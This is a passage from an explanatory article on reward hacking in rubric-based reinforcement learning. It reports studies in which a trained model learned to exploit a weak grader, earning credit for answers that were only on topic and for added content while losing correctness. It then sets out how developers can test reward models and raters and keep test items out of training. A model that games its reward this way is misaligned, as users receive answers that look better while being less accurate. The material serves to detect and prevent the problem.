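A chatbot can learn to exploit a rubric too. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model on medical and science rubrics. At regular intervals, they measured what share of the criteria the grader had newly marked as satisfied were unanimously rejected by a panel of three stronger models. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the share rose from 39% to 65% on the medical questions. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

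About a fifth of the wrongly credited criteria look like question substitution. In these cases, the rubric required a specific claim, but the grader accepted a response that was only on the right topic.

A better grader didn't solve the whole problem. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, three judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. Each setup had only one training run and all the judges were language models, but the result fits what the rubrics rewarded.

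Yang and colleagues made rubrics harder to exploit by ignoring a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. Late in training, ignoring half of them raised the stronger grader's average score from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions and from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical ones. Scores on the science questions still fell 16.4 points from their peak, compared with 21.5 without the change. Ignoring criteria probably wouldn't help much if the grader let a confident tone influence every criterion. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a complementary approach that repairs faulty criteria before training starts.

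### Where to run the test

It is cheapest to look for substitution before buying the labels. A developer can take a few hundred answers already known to be right or wrong, edit their tone, and ask one group of raters the target question and another group the proxy question. Each rater should see only one version of an answer. If the test detects substitution, the developer can supply sources, narrow the question or recruit raters with more expertise, and then test again with new items.

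The developer next tests the reward model on responses from the chatbot it will train. Several responses to each prompt are enough to estimate *r*. The developer should also take the response with the highest reward out of 16 for each prompt and measure the gain in correctness. If *r* is .3 but the gain is well below .53 SDs, the relationship between reward and correctness is already weakening at high rewards, and further training is risky.

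After training, the developer should compare the old and new chatbots' answers to fresh prompts. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends doing this with at least two starting models, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy even if the repair targeted only one of them. The developer should also retest the reward model on the new answers, because *r* may have fallen, and retest the raters if people will label those answers.

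The items for all these tests must stay out of the training data. Suppose the developer trains on pairs containing "I'm not sure, but I think". The reward model may learn to stop penalising that phrase but still penalise "probably" and "as far as I know". A test with the original phrase would show no effect of tone, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the repair had worked.

Every version of a test question has to stay out of the training pairs, not just exact duplicates, and the test should use some hedges and topics that the training pairs don't. Choosing between repairs by their test scores also fits the choice to the test, so a developer who tries ten repairs should compare them on one set of items and run the winner once on another.
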